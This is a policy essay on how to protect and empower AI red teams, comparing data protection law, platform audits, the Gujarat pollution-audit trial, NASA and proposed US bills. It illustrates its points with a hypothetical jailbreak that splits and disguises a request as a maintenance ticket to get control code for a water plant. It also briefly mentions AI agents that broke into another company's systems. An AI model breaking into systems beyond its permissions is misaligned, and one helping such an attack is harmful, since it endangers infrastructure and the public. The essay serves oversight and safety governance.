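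Directors may be hard to reach in the two days before a release, so the committee would need a member on call with the authority to delay it. Otherwise, even if the team had a direct line to the committee, the committee would not hear its concerns until a meeting the following quarter.

### How EU law protects employees who check their employers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the law and monitors whether the organisation obeys it. Article 38 covers nearly all of the five powers. The organisation must involve the officer in good time and provide the necessary resources and access. It may not tell the officer how to do these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may hold another job in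 the organisation only if the two jobs do not conflict.

Authorities have fined companies for breaking the rule on conflicts. In 2020, the Belgian data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran compliance, risk management and internal audit. In 2022, the Berlin authority fined a retail group's subsidiary €525,000 because its officer was also managing director of two firms that processed data for it, and so had to supervise his own decisions. The EU's Court of Justice set out a general test in 2023, in a case involving X-FAB Dresden, ruling that the officer cannot hold a post that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. By analogy, the head of a red team could not hold a post that involved deciding when and how to release a model.

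Resources have proved harder to secure. In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities questioned organisations and their data protection officers and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, published the results in January 2024. Recurring problems included insufficient resources, conflicts of interest and weak reporting to top management. Inadequate budgets are harder for an inspector to identify than conflicts of interest, which can be found on an organisation chart, because the inspector has to understand the work to judge how much money it needs.

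The ban on dismissal also covers only dismissal for doing the job, and a company can usually give another reason. Germany therefore requires serious cause before an employer may dismiss certain data protection officers. The Court of Justice accepted that rule in 2022, provided it doesn't prevent the dismissal of an officer who lacks the necessary qualities. Rules protecting a red team need the same exception, because keeping incompetent testers would make the team worse.

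Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a closer model because it protects a whole department that deals with risks to society. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must have a compliance function independent of its operations, with enough authority, resources and access to the management body, the company's top decision-making group. The head of compliance reports directly to that body and can warn it about risks. The company must give the Commission the head's name and must get the management body's approval before removing the head.

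If the executives who wanted the head gone sat on the management body, the company could satisfy that last condition with their votes. Legislators could require non-executive directors to approve the removal of a red team's head, and the company to notify the AI Office. The notice would let officials ask questions while the evidence was fresh, though it would not give the Office a veto.

### Evaluators whom the company hires

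External evaluators don't depend on the company for their careers, but they may depend on it for their next contract. The Code's Appendix 3.5 requires outside testing in many cases but doesn't list independence among the evaluators' qualifications. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that proposes firmer terms. Under these terms, AI companies would not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them. The evaluators would keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on what they find. Companies would use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

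The AI Office is working on a way to measure such ties. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, describes the aim as a system, or parts of one, that scores external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants generally received the proposal well, but they raised concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence.

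The report gives the Office's current views, which may change. The proposal concerns only organisations that companies engage under the Code. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop excluded the AI Act's scientific panel and the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

Scoring evaluators works better than a yes-or-no test, because some depend on a developer's money far more than others. But an average score could hide a serious conflict of interest. Suppose an evaluator scores nine out of ten for expertise, nine for operational independence and two for financial independence. Its average of 6.7 is higher than that of a rival with six in every category, even though the developer could ruin it by cancelling a contract. A minimum score in each category would rule out such an evaluator.

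Evaluators can have ties to the tested company besides funding. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that it treats relationships with family and friends too leniently, and that it allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father, who has also invested in the company. While he is evaluating the company's model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

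The example is hypothetical and shows only what the wording might allow. Longer disclosure periods and a ban on job negotiations during an evaluation would easily close most of the gaps. It is harder to answer Bak-Coleman's remaining objection that even an evaluator that takes no money has a reason to be lenient if it wants access to the next model.

### A fund that chooses and pays the evaluator

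*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that companies should no longer choose their own assessors. Leading AI companies would each pay perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. When the paper was written, this came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, comparable to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the qualifications for assessors, and select and pay them. It would also rotate them after a fixed period and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

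Under the proposal, companies would pay voluntarily, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the first money. A company could therefore leave after a critical report. A legal levy would prevent that and would also bring in companies that have never invited outside testers.

A fund cannot give evaluators access to a company's models, however. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. They recommend agreements that combine several years of funding with several years of access, including access to unreleased models, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw the funding or the access. They would also keep industry money away from whoever defines what "safe" and "tested" mean. Otherwise, independent evaluators could end up applying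 a standard that the companies had paid for.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that such arrangements change behaviour comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial run in 2009 and 2010 with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat already required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution in three seasons each year and sent the regulator a report.

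The system's rules included many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI evaluators. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, who competed on price. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. A genuine audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

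The researchers studied 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
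- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the largest reductions came at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. According to 3ie, which helped to fund the research, the regulator afterwards began to change its rules to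 make audits independent.

The trial tested all these changes together, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues explain why the parts probably depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor. Without random assignment, auditors could still attract customers by being known for leniency, and without an adequate fee, nobody would do the measurements. A pooled fund for AI that never rechecked its evaluators' work would probably be a weaker reform than the one tested.

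Red-team findings are harder to recheck than pollution measurements, because two honest red teams may find entirely different flaws, whereas two engineers who measure the same pollutant at the same outlet should get similar results. A second team can easily expose a false report about a particular attack. If an evaluator claimed that twenty attempts had all failed, but the attack worked 35 per cent of the time, twenty repeats would almost always include a success, since the chance of all twenty failing is about one in 5,500 (0.65²⁰). The second team would find it harder to tell whether the evaluator missed a flaw through bad luck, weak skills or a wish to please the company.

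Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms worked in the study, and in both years more of them volunteered for the new system than it could use. Random assignment makes less sense when only two organisations can test a model's knowledge of virology. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators falsify results, and any bias may be subtler, such as a cautious choice of tests.

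The trial does show how to design bonuses, because it rewarded auditors for accuracy, whatever they found. ZEW's *AI Act*, a proposal from an economic research institute in Mannheim, would make the developer pay more when red teamers find more unwanted behaviour, giving the developer a reason to test the model thoroughly beforehand. If the red teamers earned more as well, they might submit many trivial findings, as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did. To prevent this, ZEW would have separate validators decide whether each finding is genuine. The AI Evaluator Forum's ban on payments that depend on findings is simpler, but it would also rule out useful bounties.

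### Evaluators and officials inside the company

An external evaluator can also work inside a company for a long period, with much the same access as an employee. The AI Office calls this embedded evaluation and will hold a workshop on it in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what embedded evaluators should see, when a company may redact or delay their reports, and whether a regulator should grade them. It also raises the possibility of cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator could not move to or from the company, and of rotating individual evaluators.

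Companies have begun to accept the idea voluntarily. As Martino Lena recounts, Anthropic denied the UK AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed to embedded evaluators a few days later. Because such access is voluntary, a company can withdraw it just as quickly.

Hungary wants public officials to do the work. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, who would join a company's work during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a dangerous model. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December, arguing that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough. The proposal has no legislative text. In the United States,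 the SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Officials on site could have learned about the water-plant attack on the ninth day, when the company still had time to test other disguises. They would not need the company's permission to return for the next model. But in Hungary's version, the same officials investigate and decide whether to intervene, and these two jobs may interfere with each other. Engineers will show a half-finished model more readily to a colleague who wants to help fix it than to an official who can shut the project down. One solution would be for the team on site to investigate and recommend, while officials elsewhere decide whether to intervene.

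### What distance costs

The further testers are from the product team, the harder it is for them to learn how the model works. A tester who sits near the engineers may hear that they plan to connect the model to a customer database, and persuade them the next day to restrict its access. An outsider who arrives three weeks before release can report the same weakness, but by then the company may have built the product around unrestricted access.

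This is a strong argument against relying entirely on outsiders, but a weaker one against moving the company's own team. The GDPR deals with the same problem by requiring organisations to involve the data protection officer "properly and in a timely manner". Legislators could give a red team a similar right to attend design meetings and see early versions of a model, whoever manages the team.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules would also shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues expect the scarcest resource to be people who can test advanced models in a scientifically valid way, and most of these people work for private companies. A lifelong ban on former employees would exclude many of the best candidates. A rule that barred people only from evaluating a recent employer would exclude fewer, but it would still have to address evaluators who own shares in a competitor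 and would profit from a damaging report.

Outsiders can also be captured, meaning they come to share the interests of the companies they check. Nguyen and colleagues compare evaluators paid by AI companies to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A public salary doesn't remove this risk. In 2009, David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public, for instance by overlooking the harms that affect people most.

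These drawbacks are a reason to use two teams with different jobs. The company's own red team, with protections modelled on Articles 38 and 41, can best find flaws while engineers can still change the design. Before release, an evaluator whom the company did not choose can check whether that team searched properly. The evaluator needs the complete log for this, with the original ratings and a list of the attacks the team had no time to try.

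## Requiring executives to act on findings

Even an independent red team with plenty of time can write a report that changes nothing, because the executive responsible for the risk is free to ignore it. Some people who want "binding" findings mean that executives must reply to the red team, while others mean that the company may not release the model. The possible rules differ mainly in who makes the final decision.

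| Rule | What the company must do | Who has the final say on release | Who settles a dispute over severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Receive the report | The risk owner | Whoever writes the summary for executives |
| Written answer | Fix each finding or give written reasons for not fixing it | The risk owner | Nobody; both ratings stay on file |
| Signed acceptance | Have a named executive accept the remaining risk | The executive who signs | The same executive, after seeing both ratings |
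| Hold on release | Close every serious finding first | Whoever has the power to close a finding | A referee with no stake in the launch |
| Regulator's order | Obey, or appeal | The regulator, subject to the courts | The regulator |

A law can combine these rules, for example by requiring an answer to every finding but a signature only for serious ones. Under the three weaker rules, a company can still release a model that its red team considers dangerous. In the EU, Measures 4.2 and 7.2 of the Code of Practice make release depend on the model's systemic risks, not on individual findings.

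### The water-plant finding under each rule

Suppose the red team starts work on Monday 1 June and the company plans to release the model on 30 June. The tester reports her attack on 11 June, the ninth working day. The team's time runs out on 19 June, or on 23 June with the two extra days. The two extra weeks the team asked for would have lasted until 3 July.

**Advice.** The summary of 24 June lists the finding as "medium", the risk owner approves the release on 26 June, and the model goes out on time. If somebody later uses the attack on a real plant, both executives have an excuse. The head of engineering only gave an opinion about severity, and the risk owner never saw a finding rated "high".

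The law gives the company five working days to reply in writing. On 18 June, the head of engineering replies that the finding should be rated "medium" because an attacker would need expert knowledge of the plant. A filter will be ready by 22 June, but nobody will test other disguises because this would delay the launch. The tester responds the next day that in four of her seven successful conversations, the model itself explained which alarms would alert the operators, so the attacker would not need to know this beforehand. She keeps her rating. The company may still release the model on 30 June, but anyone with the transcripts can now check the argument for "medium", and there is a written record of who decided to stop testing and when.

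**Signed acceptance.** On 26 June the risk owner receives a form that gives both ratings and records that the attack succeeded in seven of twenty attempts, that it failed twenty times after the repair, and that the team tried only one disguise. To release the model, the risk owner must sign a sentence such as "I accept until 31 July the risk that untested disguises will work." The expiry date forces a second decision a month later. Some executives would sign without hesitation, but others would ask what two more weeks of testing would cost.

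**Hold on release.** The product's launch now depends on the rating, so the head of engineering has a much stronger reason to argue for "medium". The law therefore needs a referee, perhaps a safety specialist appointed by a board committee, and a rule that the higher rating stands until the referee decides. The referee reads the transcripts and confirms "high" on 23 June. The team keeps testing until 3 July, tries nine more disguises and finds two that work. Engineers stop the model from writing this kind of control code, however the request is disguised. The team repeats its attacks on 9 July, the referee closes the finding on 10 July, and the company releases the model on 13 July, nearly two weeks late.

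**Regulator's order.** The oversight body learns of the finding on 22 June. A week later it forbids the company to release any version that can write code for industrial machinery until an external evaluator has repeated the test. The company can challenge the order in court but must obey it in the meantime. The company could still launch on 30 June with that ability switched off, which would cost less than delaying the whole release. This works only if the oversight body learns of the attack in time and employs somebody who can judge it within a week. The nearest EU equivalent is the Commission's powers under Article 93 of the AI Act, but a single red-team report would not meet the conditions for using them.

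### What a veto does to the people who hold it

Red-team findings should be more than advice, because a finding with a number, an owner and a deadline is hard to lose track of, and an executive who has accepted a risk in writing can't later blame a committee. The record also helps the next red team, which can start with ways of disguising harmful requests that nobody has tried.

Holding a release has greater drawbacks. The red team is not responsible for the whole product, and its members may not know what a delay would do. If the new model also fixes a weakness in the old one, every week of delay keeps customers on the weaker model. An executive who can see both risks is better placed to compare them. This is a reason not to let the red team decide alone, but it is a weaker objection to a referee who rules only on how severe a finding is.

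A veto can also make a red team more timid. When the team's reports are only advice, rating a finding "high" may lead to an awkward meeting. When a high rating delays a release, it may cost the company weeks of sales, and the tester has to keep working with the people who lose their bonuses. A tester who is only fairly sure of a finding may rate it "medium" instead, or mention it in conversation and never write it down. The company would then learn less from its red team, even though the team has more formal power.

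If findings can block a release, executives can respond by testing less. Suppose a red team could examine ten areas, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of producing a finding that blocks the release. The chance of at least one such finding is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the company limits the team to four areas, the chance drops to 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴), though the model is just as dangerous. Executives could do this in good faith, since there will always be a respectable argument that the other six areas can wait.

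Finally, somebody has to define when a finding counts as closed. A rule that demanded a complete fix could block every release, since many weaknesses have none. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unfixable weakness as a class and recording each particular attack that exploits it as a separate vulnerability. In the water-plant case, the class is "the model helps if the request is split up and disguised", and the maintenance ticket is one attack in that class. A company that filters the ticket has stopped only that attack, and the rest of the class remains open. Security engineers already face this problem with Spectre, a family of attacks on modern processors that has no general cure. Manufacturers block the known versions and make new ones harder to carry out. A workable hold would require the company to stop the known attacks and show that new ones of the same class have become much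 harder. The referee would have to judge how much harder is enough.

### Whether a duty to respond avoids these costs

A duty to respond to findings leaves the final decision with the risk owner, so the red team doesn't have to judge the product as a whole. Testers also have less reason to soften their ratings, because a "high" rating requires a short written response but doesn't stop the launch.

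Requiring executives to answer findings in writing only partly solves the problem of timidity, because a written answer is also evidence that a regulator or a victim's lawyer may one day read. Company lawyers may therefore encourage testers to phone before they file a report, or route findings through the legal department so that they become confidential legal advice. A law could counter this by starting the deadline for a response when the tester records the attack in the test log, whether or not she files a formal report, and by protecting testers who record too much.

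A duty to answer findings in writing doesn't stop executives from narrowing a red team's scope, because they have to answer only for what the team finds. The remedy is an independence rule in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, under which a red team must be able to report a refusal of access as a finding. If that rule applied to AI models, an executive who kept the team away from a recruitment tool's database would have to explain the refusal in writing, just as they would an unfixed vulnerability.

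The number of findings is a more practical difficulty. A company that must answer thousands of them individually will soon automate its answers. The law could let companies group findings by class and answer each class once, requiring individual replies only to findings that the tester or the referee rates as serious. It could also require each answer to give the evidence for any change of rating, the person responsible for the repair, and the date on which the red team will repeat the attack, so that a company could not simply reply that it had noted the risk and considered it acceptable.

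A determined executive could still accept every risk and write good reasons for doing so. This may be harmless for minor findings, but if a red team finds that a model could help someone attack a water supply, the public has an interest in a stronger safeguard than a written explanation.

### How platforms answer their auditors

The Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires companies to respond to audit findings. Under Article 37, the largest platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they comply with the law. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe, according to the text quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

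The platform then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" setting out how it will carry out the recommendations (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). If it rejects any, it must explain why and describe any other steps it has taken to address the breach. X's audit report was dated 1 September 2025, and X produced its *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) the same month. Google (2025) published a non-confidential version of its response, so a duty to respond can produce a public document without revealing all of a company's confidential information.

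Nineteen providers published their first DSA audits at the end of 2024 (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). KPMG (2026) found that in the following year's audits, positive opinions rose from 72 to 79 per cent and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. The share of opinions that required a response therefore fell from 28 to 21 per cent.

These figures are encouraging but weak evidence that the duty itself works. Platforms may have fixed what the auditors criticised, or just learned how to satisfy them. There is no comparison group of platforms without the duty, and KPMG has an interest in the system because it carries out DSA audits. Platforms also choose and pay their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform. The Commission did not wait for the first audits before opening its investigation of X in December 2023, and it fined the company €120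 million two years later.

Two features would need to change for red teams. A month is too long, because a company could release the water-plant model on 30 June and answer the finding of 11 June on 11 July. The deadline should fall a fixed number of days after the finding or before release, whichever comes first. More importantly, a platform that gives a poor excuse after a negative DSA audit risks a fine for the breach of law that the auditor found. A red-team finding shows only that an attack works, so an executive who dismisses it with a poor excuse may have broken no rule, unless the law also makes the quality of the answer enforceable. Under the European Commission's rules on DSA audits, recommendations are meant to "meaningfully inform regulatory supervision", and answers to red teams could do the same if the AI Office saw them.

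### Personal responsibility in British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016 for banks and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators approve each senior manager in advance, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job.

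The regulator has to prove that a manager failed to act reasonably. The government originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it abandoned that plan in 2015, before the regime began. Anyone who writes a rule for AI executives faces a similar choice. If risk owners have to prove that they acted reasonably, they will probably demand more testing and more paperwork whose only purpose is to protect them.

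The bank TSB's computer migration closely resembles a risky product launch. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new system that failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main IT supplier properly, including the supplier's readiness for the move. By the same reasoning, a risk owner who signed for the water-plant filter without asking about other disguises could be liable even though the filter did what the engineers had promised.

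The evidence on the regime's wider effects comes mostly from people with a stake in it. In the authority's own 2020 evaluation, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. But firms know what their supervisor hopes to hear, and behaviour might have improved after a financial crisis anyway. Fines on individuals have been rare, which could mean that managers are more careful or that cases are hard to prove. Firms have also complained about the administrative work, and in 2025 the government set out to halve it.

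Signatures have a further limit in AI because it is less clear what counts as reasonable. A bank's senior managers can draw on decades of past failures to decide, but AI executives have far fewer failures to learn from, and experts disagree about how much testing is enough. Until there are accepted standards, a court might find almost any serious effort reasonable. A signature would still show who decided and what that person knew.

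### NASA and the foam strike

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. Foam had hit shuttles many times without causing a disaster, and the managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Columbia broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that NASA had left its engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, reversing the normal rule that safety must be proved.

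The Board's report of August 2003 recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA's headquarters and with no responsibility for the shuttle programme's schedule or cost. The authority would own the technical requirements and every exception to them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready for launch. Its power to define anomalies addresses the central dispute in the water-plant case, where the head of engineering lowered the rating in the same way that NASA's managers had reclassified the foam. In both organisations, the people who judged the severity of a problem were also responsible for the schedule.

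NASA created such an authority and reorganised it in 2006. It was tested that June, when the agency reviewed its plans to launch the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both went on record against launching until NASA had redesigned some of the foam on the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because a crew with a damaged shuttle could take refuge on the International Space Station. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

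In practice, the objectors could force an open decision by the most senior person, who gave reasons and took responsibility for it. That is closer to signed acceptance than to a veto. The safe landing does not prove that Griffin was right, just as earlier harmless foam strikes did not prove that foam was safe. All 22 shuttle flights after Columbia brought their crews home, but NASA had also changed the tank and begun inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so nobody can tell how much the new authority contributed.

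### Which findings should stop a release

These precedents support a graduated rule. The company would respond in writing to every class of finding, and a named executive would sign for any unresolved finding that either the tester or the referee rated "high". A hold would apply only to a short list of dangers set out in advance, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and only after the referee had confirmed the severity. EU law requires banks to draw up remediation plans after red-team tests, so some firms already have staff who do similar work.

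This gives the individual tester no veto, so she would have less reason to soften her report. The temptation to narrow the scope of testing would remain, and it would be greatest for the listed dangers because only they can stop a launch. The law would therefore have to require companies to test for those dangers as well as respond to the findings. The referee should come from outside the company or from the monitoring side that Measure 8.1 of the Code describes. The referee should record the reasons for every ruling but publish nothing. If a referee sided with the head of engineering in all of 40 disputes, an inspector could spot the pattern and examine those reasons.

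### The board decision record

A signature is worth little if the form above it says only "risks reviewed and accepted". *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, published in July 2026, proposes a fuller record for company boards. It would list:

- the plan under review and the assumptions that somebody tested
- a grade for the evidence behind each assumption
- the dangers that remain unresolved
- management's response and its corrections of fact
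- the decision, which may be to approve, approve with conditions, defer, redesign or reject
- the events that would require the board to look again.

The most useful part is the grade each assumption receives, which may be "documented", "tested", "inferred" from similar cases, "asserted", "contradicted" by evidence, or "unknown". A board should not rely on an assumption that is merely asserted, and it must treat missing evidence as a finding. If evidence contradicts an assumption, the board has to redesign the plan, reject it or explicitly accept the risk.

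The proposal concerns a company's strategy for adopting AI, such as a decision to depend on one supplier, and not the testing of models. It transfers easily, however. For the water-plant model, the record of 26 June might contain these entries:

| Assumption behind the release | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops requests disguised as maintenance tickets | Twenty failed attempts | Tested |
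| Other disguises would not work | Nobody tried any | Unknown |
| An attacker would need expert knowledge of the plant | The head of engineering's opinion, against four of the tester's transcripts | Contradicted |

In the original story, the risk owner read a one-page summary that based its "medium" rating on the third assumption. On this form, that assumption is the weakest of the three. The risk owner could still approve the release, but would have to accept the contradicted assumption by name. The proposal also includes a "falsification condition", an observable event that would show an assumption to be false. One successful attack with a new disguise would falsify the second assumption, and the board would then have to reconsider.

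Nobody has yet tried the record. The proposal suggests two experiments. In one, some boards would decide a case with the record and others without it. In the other, several reviewers would grade the same assumptions to see whether they agree. Agreement matters because a manager who could persuade a reviewer to raise a grade from "asserted" to "inferred" would have a new way to soften a finding. The proposal also warns that the work is expensive and that companies should reserve it for important decisions.

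### American bills, from advice to licences

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), or Secure AI Act, would require testing of frontier models but would not require companies to act on the findings. Senator Mark Warner's bill would make a company give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the software needed to run it. The agency's director would then share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions" against security threats.

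As the law firm King & Spalding explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill would not require a company to get approval before releasing its model or to fix anything. The company could release the model before the agency finished testing, and the bill offers no procedure for disputes over the results. It would penalize companies only for withholding access, with a fine of at least $100,000 a day after a seven-day chance to withdraw the model and hand it over.

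Under this bill, the company in the water-plant case would have had to submit its model by 9 June, two days before the tester found her attack. The agency's experts might have found the same weakness and written to the company about it. But the bill would not have required the company to act on their advice, so the head of engineering could have set the letter aside along with the tester's report. Compulsory access would still have some value because an executive may take a warning from a national security agency more seriously than one from a colleague, and the agency could warn the operators of water plants. King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the congressional session.

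OpenAI proposed a somewhat stronger arrangement in June 2026. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, and developers would have to publish its findings and say how they had responded. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is close to advisory and amounts in practice to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". She accepts that publicity and later liability would be enough for most of the plan, but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo an attack with a biological weapon. Her criticism applies more strongly to Warner's bill, which would not require the company to reply.

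The opposite worry is that a government with the power to block a model's release could do so for bad reasons or by being slow. Khan acknowledges that preventing government censorship of publication is a legitimate aim. OpenAI's plan deals with slowness by letting the company release its model if CAISI misses the deadline, so the check would be weakest when officials were busiest. Khan instead suggests a time-limited extension. A company would then know the longest possible delay in advance, and officials could not block a model indefinitely by failing to finish their review.

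By December 2026, the debate in Congress had moved towards stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would set safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, with emergency orders available almost at once. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal standards. None of the three bills has become law.

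Other proposals would apply after a model's release. A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The office of Rep. Lieu, one of the sponsors, says the Commerce Department had already used an export law "awkwardly" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Governments may therefore issue such orders even without a law written for the purpose. Such a law could let officials order narrower measures, such as switching off one ability, and could give the company a quick appeal.

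## Sharing red-team results with oversight bodies

Officials can order a company to switch off one dangerous ability only if they know the model has it. In the water-plant case, an oversight body might have learned of the attack a week before the release, months after it, or never, depending on what the law required the company to send and when.

The main benefit of sharing results is that an oversight body can compare findings from several companies, while an executive sees only one company's. The body may notice that the same way of disguising a request works on three different models. It can also spot a weakness that a company has left open through several releases. Companies object that a leak could expose dangerous details or trade secrets, and that testers will write less candidly if their words may end up in court. Officials may also receive more information than they can absorb. How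 serious these problems are depends largely on the form in which the company shares its results.

### From a summary to the raw transcripts

| What the company sends | What officials would learn in the water-plant case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The company found and addressed a problem with "multi-step cyber requests" | The company decides what to leave out |
| Register of findings | The attack worked seven times in twenty; the rating fell from "high" to "medium"; the team tried one disguise | Officials cannot tell whether the register is complete |
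| Full report | How the tester worked, and why she chose "high" | A thief would learn how to repeat the attack |
| Raw transcripts | The exact wording of the attack and the code that the model wrote | A leak would give criminals a working attack, and nobody has time to read everything |

The best default is to give oversight bodies a register that lists each class of weakness with the number of attempts and successes, every rating it received, the company's answer, and the attacks the team had no time to try. The register would leave out the wording of the attacks, so a leak would do less harm. If executives must answer findings in writing, most of the register will already exist.

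Officials can compare companies only if the register includes the number of attempts. Suppose that the maintenance-ticket attack works in seven of twenty attempts on one company's model, one of twenty on a second company's and none of five on a third's. The third model may not be the safest, because five failed attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as 45 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45, at 95 per cent confidence).

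Transcripts are the best evidence, but there are too many for officials to read. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. An official who spent one minute on each would need 2,350 hours, well over a working year. Officials should be able to choose entries from the register and read the conversations behind them, on the company's premises or through a secure terminal. They could then check the company's account without holding a collection of working attacks that somebody might steal.

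### Before release, every quarter or after an incident

Reporting results before a model's release gives officials a chance to intervene, but it ties the testing to the launch date, when the company is in the greatest hurry. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) repeats an argument from METR and other evaluators that periodic reports save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch. Periodic reports can also cover models that a company uses internally and may never release.

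Quarterly reports can be slow to reach officials. If the water-plant company reported at the end of each quarter, officials would learn of the 11 June finding on 30 June, the day of the release, and would learn of a finding made on 1 July almost three months after it was made. The register could therefore go to the oversight body every quarter, with an immediate notice whenever a referee confirmed a serious finding about one of the listed dangers, such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

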